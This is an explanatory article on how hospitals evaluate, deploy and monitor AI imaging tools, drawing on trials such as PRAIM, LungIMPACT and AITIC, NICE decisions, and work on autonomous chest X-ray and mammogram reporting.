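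The second argument is that some failures appear only in live use. A British randomised trial called LungIMPACT tested whether using AI to put suspicious chest X-rays first in the queue would speed up diagnosis. The London hospital trust UCLH (2026) reports that the median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34. But patients waited a median of 53 days for a CT scan with or without the software, according to ReachMD's *AI Chest X-Ray Prioritization Did Not Shorten Lung Cancer Pathway* (2026), and they were not diagnosed any sooner. The trial's principal investigator, Nick Woznitza, said that the rest of the system could not keep up with the faster reports. Researchers could not have learned this by showing stored X-rays to radiologists, because such a study has no queue for the CT scanner. The result also supports people who want proof first, since it took a randomised trial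 to show that faster reports had not led to faster diagnosis.

The third argument is that doctors learn a tool's limits by working with it. A radiologist who has watched a program mistake the same kind of harmless calcification for a bleed 20 times has learned about a weakness that she won't find in a regulatory summary. This works well for false alarms, which she can often recognise on the image, but badly for missed cancers, which she may never hear about. Learning on the job works much better for fractures than for screening, because the definitive report often corrects the first reader within days.

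### Two NICE decisions, two answers

NICE has applied both approaches to imaging AI within 16 months. It uses "early value assessments" to judge whether the NHS can use a promising technology while evidence is still being collected.

| | Lung cancer on chest X-rays | Fractures in urgent care |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | September 2023: research only | January 2025: four tools may be used for two years while their makers gather evidence; a fifth is for research only |
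| Evidence on readers with and without the software | Six studies, with no clear information on who had referred the patients | 16 studies, which typically found higher sensitivity and no loss of specificity |
| Who would use the software | The radiologist or radiographer who writes the report | The nurse or doctor who makes the first reading |
| Does a specialist normally read the image afterwards? | No | Yes, for the definitive report |

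NICE's lung cancer assessment covered patients whose family doctor had sent them for an X-ray, mostly to rule out a cancer they were unlikely to have. It found no study of how accurately clinicians read these patients' X-rays with the software's help. The available studies were all retrospective, and some left out poor-quality images or small nodules. Ten of the 14 products had no relevant evidence. The committee worried that the software could miss cancers or lead to CT scans for healthy people. It also found no study showing that radiologists read X-rays faster with the software.

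The fracture evidence was better, but not by as much as the opposite decisions suggest. NICE acknowledged that none of the 16 studies took place in British urgent care and that most were retrospective. Clinical experts also thought that the unaided readers in the studies had done worse than staff do in practice, which would exaggerate the software's benefit. In the economic model that NICE used to judge value for money, one product, Rayvolve, had a specificity of 67% to 75%, compared with 87% for unaided readers. But the figures for Rayvolve and unaided readers came from different studies, and Rayvolve's maker said that the study of Rayvolve had used an outdated version.

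NICE's view of the risk probably mattered as much as the accuracy figures. A clinician still decides on treatment and a specialist still reviews the X-ray, so someone has a good chance of correcting an error before it does lasting harm. With chest X-rays, the software would be helping the person whose report is normally final, so a later check is less likely to catch an error.

NICE permits the use of fracture tools on the condition that the companies have agreements in place to collect the missing evidence, confirm every year that they are collecting it, and submit it after two years. It may withdraw the guidance if they don't. That makes this a fairly strict form of early use, whereas American clinics could go on using CAD for years after the results were bad.

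Neither decision has changed. The fracture guidance has a new number, but NICE says the recommendations are the same, and the two years from publication end in January 2027. The lung guidance still limited the software to research in mid-2026, though NICE lets centres that already use it continue if they evaluate it properly and a clinician reviews every image. NICE has continued to assess other imaging tools, and Healthcare Today's *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer* (2026) reports that draft guidance from December recommends five of them.

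### PRAIM: nearly half a million women and a free choice

The best evidence that early use can produce useful data is the German PRAIM study, published by Eisemann and colleagues in 2025. It covered 463,094 women, 12 screening sites and 119 radiologists in the national breast screening programme between July 2021 and February 2023. As in Sweden, two radiologists read each mammogram independently.

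The software, from the Berlin company Vara, tagged exams as normal if it rated them very unlikely to show cancer. It also had a "safety net" for exams it rated highly suspicious. If a radiologist called one of these normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could change the reading or keep it. The alert came only after the radiologist had made a judgement, so it worked as a check on the first reading.

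Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, or 17.6% more with AI after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women with AI, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. These results come from ordinary clinics and resemble those of the MASAI trial.

Nobody assigned women to the two groups at random, however. For each exam, radiologists chose whether to read in the AI viewer or their usual one, and the exam counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two radiologists used the AI viewer. This choice can create a difference between the groups even if the software has no effect.

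Suppose that 100,000 women have mammograms and that radiologists would find the same 600 cancers with or without AI. The software tags 60,000 exams as normal, and these contain 12 of the cancers, while the other 40,000 contain 588. If radiologists use the AI viewer for half of the normal exams but for 60% of the others, the AI group has 54,000 women and about 359 cancers, or 6.6 per 1,000. The remaining 46,000 women have about 241 cancers, or 5.2 per 1,000. The detection rate appears 27% higher in the AI group, although the software led to no additional cancers being found. If radiologists had preferred the AI viewer for exams tagged as normal, the same effect would have made a useful tool look less effective.

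Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for which radiologists had read each exam and for what the software had predicted, so that they were comparing similar exams read by similar people. This deals with the imbalance in the example above, but not with unrecorded reasons for choosing a viewer. For instance, a radiologist might avoid the AI viewer on hurried days and also miss more cancers on those days.

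The safety net provides a partial check that does not depend on comparing the groups. It raised 3,959 alerts among the 260,739 women in the AI group. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, and 204 of these women had cancer. That is one cancer for every 19 alerts, so radiologists have far more reason to take them seriously than CAD's thousands of false marks. The 204 cancers amount to about 0.8 per 1,000 women, not far below the difference of 1.0 between the groups. Some would have been found anyway because the second radiologist had noticed them, so the true gain from the alerts is smaller. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the whole difference came from the choice of viewer.

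PRAIM also had no data on interval cancers at publication, so it can't show how many of the extra cancers were clinically important. Some of the researchers worked for Vara. The study is good evidence that the software helped radiologists find more cancers in routine screening, though a randomised trial of the same size would be stronger evidence.

### Running the tool where nobody can see it

Supervised deployment usually includes safeguards beyond a radiologist's check of each result. A careful hospital would begin in shadow mode, running the tool on live scans and storing its output without showing it to clinicians. Wrong outputs pose no risk to patients at this stage. The hospital can check whether the software receives the right images, how often it fails or rejects a scan, and how many alerts it would raise on a busy night. It can also compare the stored outputs with the reports radiologists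 wrote without the tool's help.

A study of brain aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery that can burst, was in effect a large shadow-mode test. According to Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026), researchers at the US health system Northwell Health ran an FDA-cleared program from Aidoc on 3,856 CT scans of blood vessels, while radiologists read the scans as usual without seeing the program's results.

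The program agreed with the radiologists in more than 96% of cases. It found 84.6% of true cases, compared with 71.8% for the radiologists, but 78.2% of its positive calls were correct, compared with 92.7% of theirs. It found 55 true cases that the radiologists had not reported, which would raise the number found by 39%.

These percentages imply that the radiologists found about 140 cases, while the program found about 165 and raised about 46 false alarms. A radiologist who checked every alert would therefore find about 55 more cases and have to dismiss about 46 false alarms, which is a very good tradeoff. The program also missed about 30 cases that the radiologists found, which is a strong reason to keep radiologists reading.

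But the 140 and the 55 add up to about 195 cases, which matches the total implied by the reported sensitivities. The study seems to have included only aneurysms that the radiologist or the program found. Any that both missed would be absent from the total, making both sensitivities too high. None of these radiologists had seen the program's results, so the study also did not test the headline claim that AI "helps radiologists detect more" aneurysms. A hospital that runs a tool in shadow mode can see what it could add, but still has to find out how much of that radiologists would accept.

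### How many cases a local check needs

The next step is local validation, which tests the tool's accuracy on the hospital's own patients. Sensitivity depends only on people who have the disease, and this makes it surprisingly hard to measure. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the standard formula gives

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 139 diseased cases.

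If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer at screening, a clinic needs about 23,000 exams to collect 139 cancer cases. A clinic that performs 5,000 mammograms a year would need more than four and a half years. After one year, it would have about 30 cases, and its estimate could easily be 11 points too high or too low. In the earlier example of head scans, 50 in 1,000 show bleeding, so about 2,800 scans would be enough, and a large hospital could finish in months.

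Specificity is much easier to measure than sensitivity. Measuring a specificity of 90% to the same precision takes 139 people without the disease, which a screening clinic sees in a week or two. A hospital can therefore soon find out how many false alarms a tool raises, but it may need years to find out how many cancers the tool misses.

A hospital can run the tool on old scans from patients with confirmed disease, which gives it 139 cases as quickly as staff can find them in the archive. The scans must include cancers that the hospital's radiologists originally missed, or the test will cover only cancers that people can already find. Several hospitals can also pool their results, though a pooled figure may hide poor performance at one of them.

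### Switching it on, and deciding when to switch it off

If the tool passes, the hospital can release it in stages, perhaps first to a few radiologists or for one type of scan. NICE suggests that clinicians interpret the X-ray before seeing the AI result, to reduce over-reliance. This also leaves a record of who changed their mind and whether they were right. NICE asks for clear local protocols so that staff know what to do when they disagree with the software.

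A staged release also allows a fair test. A hospital that plans to introduce a tool gradually could randomly choose which scans get it first. This would be no slower than any other gradual plan, and it would avoid the bias that arises when radiologists choose when to use the tool, which PRAIM had to correct for afterwards.

Once the tool is in full use, someone has to watch for drift, a change in performance as patients, scanners or software versions change. The simplest measure is the share of scans the tool flags, which a computer can calculate every day without any diagnoses. In the earlier example, a tool with 90% sensitivity and specificity flags 140 of 1,000 head scans. If its specificity falls to 85%, it will flag about 188, which is far outside normal variation. But if its sensitivity falls to 80%, it will flag 135. The count varies by more than that by chance, so the hospital could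 miss twice as many bleeds without noticing any change in the share of scans flagged. To detect this, staff have to follow up patients and find the bleeds the tool missed.

Finally, before the tool goes live, the hospital should write a withdrawal rule that states what result would lead it to switch the tool off and who has the authority to do so. A sensible rule is difficult to write when a clinic sees few cancers. Suppose the clinic with 30 cancers a year decides to withdraw any tool that finds 24 (80%) or fewer. In about one year in 14, this rule would by chance withdraw a tool whose true sensitivity is still 90%, and in more than four years out of ten it would keep a tool whose true sensitivity has fallen to 80%. A clinic of this size therefore can't monitor a screening tool alone and needs data from other clinics or a national registry.

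### Who does these checks

Many hospitals do not do the checks that the case for early use depends on. Nong and colleagues (*Health Affairs*, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of US hospitals and found that about 65% used AI or other predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. The figures are only a loose guide to imaging, because most of these models predict outcomes such as which inpatients will get worse. They are also a poor measure of how thorough the tests were, since a hospital that checked a model once could count the same as one that monitors it every month.

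The NHS in England introduced chest imaging AI on a large scale and paid researchers to study what happened. Its AI Diagnostic Fund, announced in 2023, gave £21 million to 12 regional imaging networks covering 66 of England's 124 acute hospital trusts. According to Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), a sponsored article by the consultancy KPMG, NHS England designed the fund to avoid small trials and put AI straight into everyday practice.

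The first phase of the evaluation found that even getting started was slow. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, interviewed staff and suppliers, watched planning meetings and read 166 documents. The NHS had expected the tools to go live from December 2023, but 24 of the 66 trusts were using them by November 2024, and 43 were by June 2025. Busy staff had little time to take part, local IT systems differed, and suppliers that lost bids challenged the decisions, some through lawyers. Some of the people choosing between products weren't confident that they could tell them apart.

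The researchers described the second phase in *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), an interview on the website of the health think tank Nuffield Trust. Staff mostly liked the tools and found the second check reassuring. Where the researchers could measure it, the software had moved about 90% of the X-rays with a high suspicion of cancer up the queue. Patients whose high-suspicion X-rays were not moved up may have waited longer as others went ahead of them.

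After deployment, the number of patients followed up rose at some trusts and fell at others, and the researchers could not say why. The economic analysis found lower costs and a negligible health gain compared with the period just before deployment. One trust had to stop using its tool because the supplier went bankrupt, which no accuracy study would have predicted.

Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, one of the evaluators, said he was most surprised by how poorly equipped many trusts were to monitor the tools' effects. Monitoring ability had apparently not been a factor in deciding which sites received the money. This is a serious problem for the early-use view because hospitals are supposed to learn from a tool while using it, and many of these trusts lacked the data to learn much.

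In June 2026, three months after the evaluation and LungIMPACT appeared, the Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026) still announced £20 million to put chest X-ray AI in every English trust by 2029. It called the technology "proven", although NICE still recommended it only for research. NICE had listed the AI Diagnostic Fund among the projects that would help supply the missing evidence.

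The department based its claim partly on early data showing that analysis took four days on average, compared with eight previously for the most complex cases. A comparison with earlier months can't separate the software's effect from that of other changes, such as extra staff. Even if the software caused the whole improvement, LungIMPACT had just shown that a faster report does not necessarily get a patient to a CT scan sooner. The government may still be right about chest X-ray AI. But a health service that expands a programme before resolving mixed results is no longer using it as a test, and England now has fewer hospitals without the software for comparison.

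### When the AI helps to write its own exam answers

The main objection to early use is that it can make a tool harder to evaluate, even in hospitals that monitor carefully. To judge a tool, a hospital needs a reference standard, an independent record of what each scan showed. This is usually the radiologist's report, which is independent of the tool only until the tool goes live. After that, radiologists see the AI's output before signing, so their reports may repeat its mistakes.

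Suppose 50 patients have bleeding and the tool flags 45 of them. Radiologists confirm all 45 and, reading as carefully as they would without the tool, find 4 of the 5 it missed. If the hospital measures the tool against their reports, its sensitivity is 45 of 49, or 92%. Now suppose that after a year with the tool, radiologists look less carefully at unflagged scans and find only 1 of the 5. The reports then contain 46 bleeds, and the tool's measured sensitivity rises to 98%. The hospital's monitoring shows an improvement, although the software has not changed and three more patients have gone home with a missed bleed. If radiologists always followed the tool, its measured sensitivity would be 100%.

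Something similar has already happened in published studies. A clinical expert told NICE that some of the fracture studies had included the AI's result in the reference standard. One of those studies supplied the accuracy figures for three of the four approved tools in NICE's economic model.

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) examined how far a tool's apparent benefit depends on the standard researchers choose. In their crossover study, 51 Hungarian high-school students looked for signs of osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with a deliberately imperfect AI and once without. The two sessions were 28 days apart, and their order was random. In the AI session, students gave their own answer before they saw the AI's.

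The researchers had trained the AI on labels from a public image collection, and they first scored the students' answers against labels from the same collection. By this standard, the AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a clear improvement. They then asked a radiologist and two radiology trainees to grade the X-rays without seeing those labels or the AI's output. The panel judged 23 of the 50 images too uncertain to call. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, an increase that could have been due to chance in the main analysis.

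Most of the original gain had come from the 23 uncertain images, where the AI had steered students towards the collection's labels. The benefit almost vanished when the researchers kept all 50 images and counted the uncertain ones as healthy. Counting them as diseased left a small benefit that could again have been due to chance.

This warning is useful, but the study's conditions differed from those in a hospital. The readers were teenagers, the AI was designed to be right only 70% of the time, and no one had used AI to write the original labels. The panel members often disagreed with one another, and Baltay and colleagues don't claim that their standard was closer to the truth. The study shows that the same decisions by the same people can make an AI look helpful or nearly useless, depending on the answer key, but we can't infer from it how much AI-assisted reports distort the monitoring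 of real radiology tools.

The best reply from supporters of early use is to judge the tool by outcomes outside the reading room, such as a biopsy, an operation, or a cancer that appears in a registry two years later. A tumour will grow regardless of what the report said, which is why interval cancers are so valuable in breast screening and why PRAIM will be more convincing when it includes them. But these results arrive slowly, and many findings on a scan never lead to an operation or a registry entry.

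Hospitals can also preserve some independent readings. They can record each doctor's opinion before the AI result appears, as Baltay and colleagues did. This gives an independent reading of every scan, although doctors who know that help is coming may not try as hard. They could instead hide the AI's output on a random sample of scans. With 10,000 head scans a year, a 5% sample would contain about 25 bleeds, enough to notice a serious problem after a few years. The same sample of 10,000 mammograms would contain 3 cancers, which is far too few.

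A hospital can keep a set of scans from before the tool arrived, with confirmed diagnoses that no AI has influenced, and run every new version of the tool on them. This will reveal a faulty update, but not a change in the hospital's patients or in how its radiologists behave.

The problem is easier to solve for fracture tools, because a specialist reads the X-ray after the first reader anyway and writes the definitive report. If hospitals hid the software's marks from the specialist, that report would remain an independent check on both the first reader and the AI. The specialist would lose any help from the marks, but in the study NICE cites, radiologists' sensitivity rose only from 92% to 95% when they used such software.

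## The case for dividing the work between doctor and AI

Whether a hospital waits for proof or starts early under supervision, its radiologists usually end up reading scans with the software's opinion beside them. Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, think this arrangement is the problem. They argued in a July 2025 editorial in *Radiology* that AI and radiologists should have separate jobs. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar said in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025).

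Suppose that on 100 scans a radiologist is right 80 times and the software 85 times. Both are right on 70 scans and both are wrong on 5. They disagree on the other 25, where the software is right 15 times and the radiologist 10. If she always knew when to choose the software's reading over her own, she would get 95 right. If she tossed a coin at each disagreement, she would get about 82 or 83, which is worse than the software alone. To beat the software, she has to choose correctly in more than 15 of the 25 disagreements, and those are likely to be the hard scans.

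Rajpurkar's team found that AI help did not improve accuracy on average in an experiment with 227 radiologists, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. Rajpurkar also has a commercial interest: Orenstein (2025), in *Getting Along With AI*, reports that Rajpurkar and his father founded a2z Radiology AI, the maker of a2z-Drafter. In the same article, Rajpurkar concedes that the evidence of bias comes from narrow tools, and that results might differ with software that covers a whole scan. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, instead concludes from the disappointing results that doctors need training in how to use AI. But he agrees that software may do best without oversight on some screening exams that are almost certainly normal.

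### Three ways to split the work

In the "AI-first" model, software does an early part of the job before the radiologist interprets the scan. Suppose a man who has had bowel cancer arrives for a CT scan, and the order form says only "abdominal pain". The software searches his records and writes a short history with the type of cancer and the date of his operation, so the radiologist reads the scan knowing what to look for. A physician's summary of the editorial, on the Kent Hospitals website, describes a test in which histories written by GPT-4 included the original cancer diagnosis 99.5% of the time, compared with 89% for the usual ones. However, Carey reports in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* that Rajpurkar and Topol think software must get much better at handling patients' records before hospitals use it widely for this.

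The "doctor-first" model reverses the order. A radiologist reads a chest CT with no AI marks on it and dictates that there is a small nodule in the right lung. The software turns her findings into a concise impression and suggests when to repeat the scan, and she checks the text and signs it. The software can't influence what she sees, but it also can't help her find a nodule she has overlooked.

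Rajpurkar and Topol favour "case allocation", in which each scan is read by the software, a radiologist or both, depending on the case. For example, three people might have chest X-rays. The software classifies the first as normal with high confidence and reports it without a radiologist. The second shows a complicated mixture of old scarring and new shadows, so it goes to a radiologist. The third falls in between, and a radiologist reads it with the software's help. A milder version changes only how many radiologists read each scan, as in the MASAI trial, where only the riskiest mammograms went to a second reader.

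### Where to set the threshold

To divide the work, the software gives each scan a score for how likely it is to be abnormal, and the hospital chooses two cut-offs. The software reports scans below the lower cut-off as normal. It also acts without a doctor on scans above the upper one, for example by calling the patient back. A doctor reads the scans in between. Vara (2026), the company whose software PRAIM tested, calls this "decision referral". PRAIM's safety net was a more cautious version of the upper cut-off because it only alerted the radiologist.

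The lower cut-off determines how much reading the hospital saves and how much disease it misses. Danish researchers measured this trade-off on chest X-rays from 1,961 hospital patients, in a study described in RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024). Two radiologists who could not see the software's output judged that 1,231 of the X-rays showed something worth reporting and 730 did not. The researchers then tried different cut-offs. These counts follow from their percentages:

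| | Normal X-rays that need no radiologist (of 730) | Abnormal X-rays reported as normal (of 1,231) |
|---|---|---|
| Software set to 99.9% sensitivity | 179 | 1 |
| Software set to 98.0% sensitivity | 385 | 25 |
| Radiologists' original reports | none | 158 |

Moving from the strict setting to the looser one takes another 230 X-rays off the radiologists' list, and 24 of them, about one in ten, are abnormal. The software still catches 98% of all abnormal X-rays at the looser setting, compared with 99% at the strict one. One X-ray that it would have wrongly cleared only at the looser setting came from a 67-year-old woman whose radiologist had sent her for a CT scan.

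To choose a cut-off, a hospital has to decide how bad a miss is. If *p* is the chance that a scan is abnormal, *H* the harm of missing the abnormality and *c* the cost of a reading, the software should report the scan without a radiologist when *p* × *H* is less than *c*. This rule assumes that a radiologist would always catch the abnormality. A hospital that considers one miss as bad as 200 unnecessary readings should clear only scans with less than a 1 in 200 chance of being abnormal, so it would reject the looser Danish setting.

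The radiologists' original reports missed 158 abnormal X-rays, far more than the software did at either setting. But when the researchers set the software to miss 158 as well, its mistakes were more serious on average. The lead researcher, Louis Plesner, thinks this is because radiologists consider the patient's clinical situation and the software doesn't. The software needed a sensitivity of 95.4% to match the radiologists' rate of critical misses, about 1%, according to Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads*. The radiologists' own sensitivity was 87.2%, so a hospital that required only the same sensitivity from the software would be lowering its standard of care.

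A cut-off that works in one place may not work in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography software in the background at 12 NHS sites, they had to reset the cut-off because of a shift in the data.

### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

The best recent test in ordinary hospitals ran in shadow mode at five NHS sites for a year. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) compared a commercial program's output with radiologists' reports on 63,083 adult chest X-rays. The program called 12,422 of them (20%) normal. Experts reviewed those where the radiologist's report disagreed and found 31 clinically significant misses.

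Storey and colleagues report a miss rate of 0.05%, which is 31 out of all 63,083 X-rays. But the program would have sent most of the 63,083 X-rays to a radiologist. Among the 12,422 it would have cleared, the miss rate is 31 in 12,422, or about 1 in 400. The true rate may be higher because, as in the Northwell aneurysm study, nobody counted what the software and the radiologist both missed.

ChestLink, a program from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, did slightly better in an audit covered in AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. It reported 9,821 X-rays as normal with high confidence, about a quarter of those that clinicians had called normal, with 15 clinically significant disagreements, or about 1 in 650. So on hospital patients these programs make few serious mistakes but leave most of the reading to people.

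Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies and found that the share of X-rays the software could clear ranged from 15% to 99.8%. Their counts, some of which they had to reconstruct from published percentages, show why one error rate is not enough:

| | X-rays cleared | Abnormal X-rays missed | Errors per 10,000 cleared |
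|---|---|---|---|
| Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | 71.5% | 3.8% | 8 |
| General population, India | 99.8% | 33.3% | 10 |
| Hospital patients, Singapore | 28.6% | 2.4% | 499 |

The Indian program missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, yet by the last column alone it seems about 50 times safer than the one in Singapore. Few people in the Indian study had anything wrong with them, so a program that called everyone normal would have made only 30 errors per 10,000. Judging an autonomous tool therefore requires both the share of abnormal X-rays it misses and the rate in the last column. Screening is still the natural place to start, because disease is rare there and each normal result is more likely to be correct.

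Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such systems are ready for clinical practice, a stronger conclusion than their evidence supports. They give most prominence to a live study from Moscow, led by Vasilev, with 290 misses and no false alarms in 575,549 X-rays. Those figures would require 45% of the people screened to have had abnormal X-rays, but the review gives the usual range as 1% to 20%. The reviewers seem to have counted every X-ray that the software passed to a doctor as a correct alarm. The number of misses may be accurate, but a hospital cannot use the count of zero false alarms to estimate how much reading the software would save.

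Researchers also disagree about what "normal" means. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that a normal X-ray in a healthy young person may look very different from one in an older patient with chronic lung disease. If "normal" includes harmless signs of age, the software can clear many more X-rays, but it must also judge which signs are harmless.

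### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

In the Spanish AITIC trial, researchers put the mammograms of 31,301 women through standard double reading and, in parallel, an AI-based procedure. In the AI-based procedure, AI software reported low-risk exams as normal and two radiologists read the rest with its support. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* that this procedure reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women.

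It also raised the recall rate by 14.8%, which failed the non-inferiority test according to the trial's abstract, although Allegretto's news report, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, says it passed. Allegretto gives the recall rates as 4.8% and 5.5%, or about 220 extra recalls for 30 extra cancers. That is about seven recalls per extra cancer, far fewer than the 157 that Fenton's team estimated for CAD.

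The trial is strong evidence that software can take over a lot of screening work, but weaker evidence for having doctors and AI work separately. The software classified the exams it cleared as normal, so the extra cancers all came from exams that radiologists read with AI support, which is the arrangement Rajpurkar and Topol criticise. Dividing the work reduced the workload, but the AI support was probably what led to the extra cancers being found. Every woman also had a standard reading, so no one was cleared by the software alone.

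The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that Vara's September 2026 certification allows its AI to clear mammograms on its own, though only in organised screening. The company cites PRAIM as its evidence, but PRAIM tested double reading with AI support. A screening programme that adopted autonomous reporting on the basis of PRAIM would be relying on a study that did not test it.

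### Where the law allows it

In the European Union, ChestLink already has a CE mark for reporting chest X-rays with no abnormality. A clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, uses it to separate normal from abnormal X-rays at preventive check-ups, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. A CE mark does not require anyone to use a product, and Vara acknowledges that some countries' screening guidelines do not yet permit autonomous reporting.

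British law forbids AI from issuing radiology reports on its own. Nash and colleagues explained in April 2026 that the regulations on medical radiation require a human to sign off every report, so Parliament or ministers would have to change them first. Data protection law would probably also entitle patients to refuse a purely automated diagnosis, and many might do so. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

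The United States has allowed autonomous diagnosis outside radiology since 2018, when the FDA authorised IDx-DR to look for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs without a clinician interpreting them. In an older report, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, Ridley writes that radiologists' organisations argued such software was nowhere near safe enough to replace radiologists. No country has settled who is liable when nobody has read the scan.

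### Editing a draft instead of writing a report

Report-drafting software writes the report, and the doctor edits it. This is a real division of labour if the radiologist has already read the scan and the software only words her findings. But if the software interprets the images first, she has to decide whether to believe each sentence, which is the problem Rajpurkar and Topol wanted to avoid.

AI drafts are approaching the quality of radiologists' own reports. A review article, *Evolving and Novel Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Imaging*, cites results for a model called Flamingo-CXR. Radiologists rated its reports on outpatient chest X-rays as equal to or better than human ones in 77.7% of cases and preferred the human report in the rest. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), a preprint on a model trained on Mayo Clinic data, 97.4%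 of the sentences in AI reports were acceptable, compared with 97.8% in the originals. If a report has eight sentences and errors fall at random, about 19% of the AI reports would contain at least one unacceptable sentence for an editor to find, against 16% of the originals.

The most impressive figures come from a company and have not appeared in a journal. In November 2026, Mosaic Clinical Technologies announced that 91.2% of its chest X-ray drafts were free of errors, compared with 83.0% of radiologists' original reports. It also said its models found about 40% more of the important conditions it checked for. That figure includes what the software added but not what radiologists found and the software missed. The company produced these drafts from old scans, so the results don't show what happens to the errors when a busy radiologist edits the text.

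Mosaic also reports that radiologists became 27% more efficient on CT and 31% on X-rays. Hall (2026) reported in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation* that Mosaic's March figure for chest X-rays was 18%. The November comparison had no control group. It compares radiologists who had read at least 50 drafts with their own earlier speed, so it excludes anyone who tried the software briefly and gave up.

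Even a real gain in speed needs checking, because it could come from spending less time on the image. Suppose a radiologist spends 60 seconds examining an X-ray and 30 seconds dictating. If "31% more efficient" means 31% more X-rays an hour, each one now takes about 69 seconds, a saving of 21. She could save that much on dictation alone, but to save more than 30 seconds she would have to spend less time on the image. Mosaic says it monitors how long radiologists take to sign and how often they change a draft. Those are the right things to measure, and publishing the results would help more than publishing another detection rate.

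### Trusting a rule instead of a result

Dividing the work still requires trust. Radiologists no longer have to judge the AI's output on each cleared scan, but the hospital has to trust the rule that cleared it, and one badly chosen threshold affects thousands of patients. However, a rule is much easier to test than a person's judgement. A hospital can run a threshold on last year's scans and count the mistakes before using it for patients, but nobody can know in advance which outputs a tired radiologist will believe.

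That is a good reply if the score contains the relevant information. Nash and colleagues describe a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. A radiologist who reads the request form might suggest the scan. They propose letting the doctor who ordered the X-ray ask for a radiologist's review, but this helps only if that doctor has reason to doubt the result.

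A harder problem is that nobody sees the errors in scans that no doctor reads. Vara's monitoring system tracks each site's cancer detection and recall rates, among other signals, and returns the site to full radiologist reading if these move outside set limits. This should catch a sudden failure. But if a site screens 20,000 women a year and 6 in 1,000 have a cancer that screening would find, it should find 120 cancers, give or take about 11 by chance. If the software began to mark one in 20 of these cancers as normal, the site would find 114, and the drop would look like chance variation.

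Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists also read a random selection of the X-rays that the software calls normal. At the error rate in the NHS shadow-mode study, a 5% sample of a year's cleared X-rays from all five sites would contain about 620 images, including one or two significant misses. If the error rate doubled, the sample would contain about three. These checks, like the other small samples a hospital can collect, can therefore reveal that a tool is broken but can't detect a slow decline in its accuracy.

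The exams left to radiologists are also harder. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who see mostly abnormal scans will tire, lose their sense of what normal looks like and make more mistakes, and that trainees will never acquire that sense. In AITIC, radiologists would have read a little over a third of the exams, and cancers would have been almost three times as common in those exams, at about 20 per 1,000. This could help patients, since people search more carefully when they expect to find something, but it could also exhaust radiologists. AITIC did not separate the two effects.

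Hospitals can reduce the strain by scheduling more breaks and by returning some of the cleared scans to the radiologists' list. If those scans are chosen at random and not marked as cleared, they also serve as the safety check. At the NHS sites, returning one in ten would have cut the share of X-rays that radiologists could skip from about 20% to 18%.

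## What radiologists' trust rests on

Ideally, radiologists' trust in an AI tool would rest on evidence that it is accurate. They say accuracy matters a great deal to them, but few can measure it, so they also judge a tool by who made it, what colleagues think of it and how smoothly it runs.

### What 18 radiologists said

Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026), in *From resistance to reliance*, interviewed 18 radiologists at two hospitals, one in Amsterdam and one in Zurich, for a median of half an hour each. All of them had used AI in clinical work or research, and seven had helped to train, test or develop it. The researchers counted how many people mentioned each theme:

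| | Radiologists who mentioned it (of 18) | What they had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 18 | Results that are ready when they open the scan, with few false alarms to check |
| Accuracy and reliability | 17 | Few errors, and steady performance across cases and scanners |
| The institution behind the tool | 16 | A preference for universities and hospitals over companies |
| Evidence of performance | 11 | Statistics, large trials and peer-reviewed papers |
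| Colleagues' opinions | 10 | Good experiences of people they knew or respected |
| Transparency | 9 | Who built the tool, how it reaches a result and what could make it fail |

These counts show what radiologists mention when they talk about trust, but not how much each factor matters to them. Someone who mentioned the developer's reputation in passing counts the same as someone who would refuse any company's product. The interview guide also covered reputation, so the interviewers probably raised the subject themselves. Most participants ranked accuracy first, and two said a developer's good reputation might persuade them to try a tool, but its performance would decide whether they adopted it.

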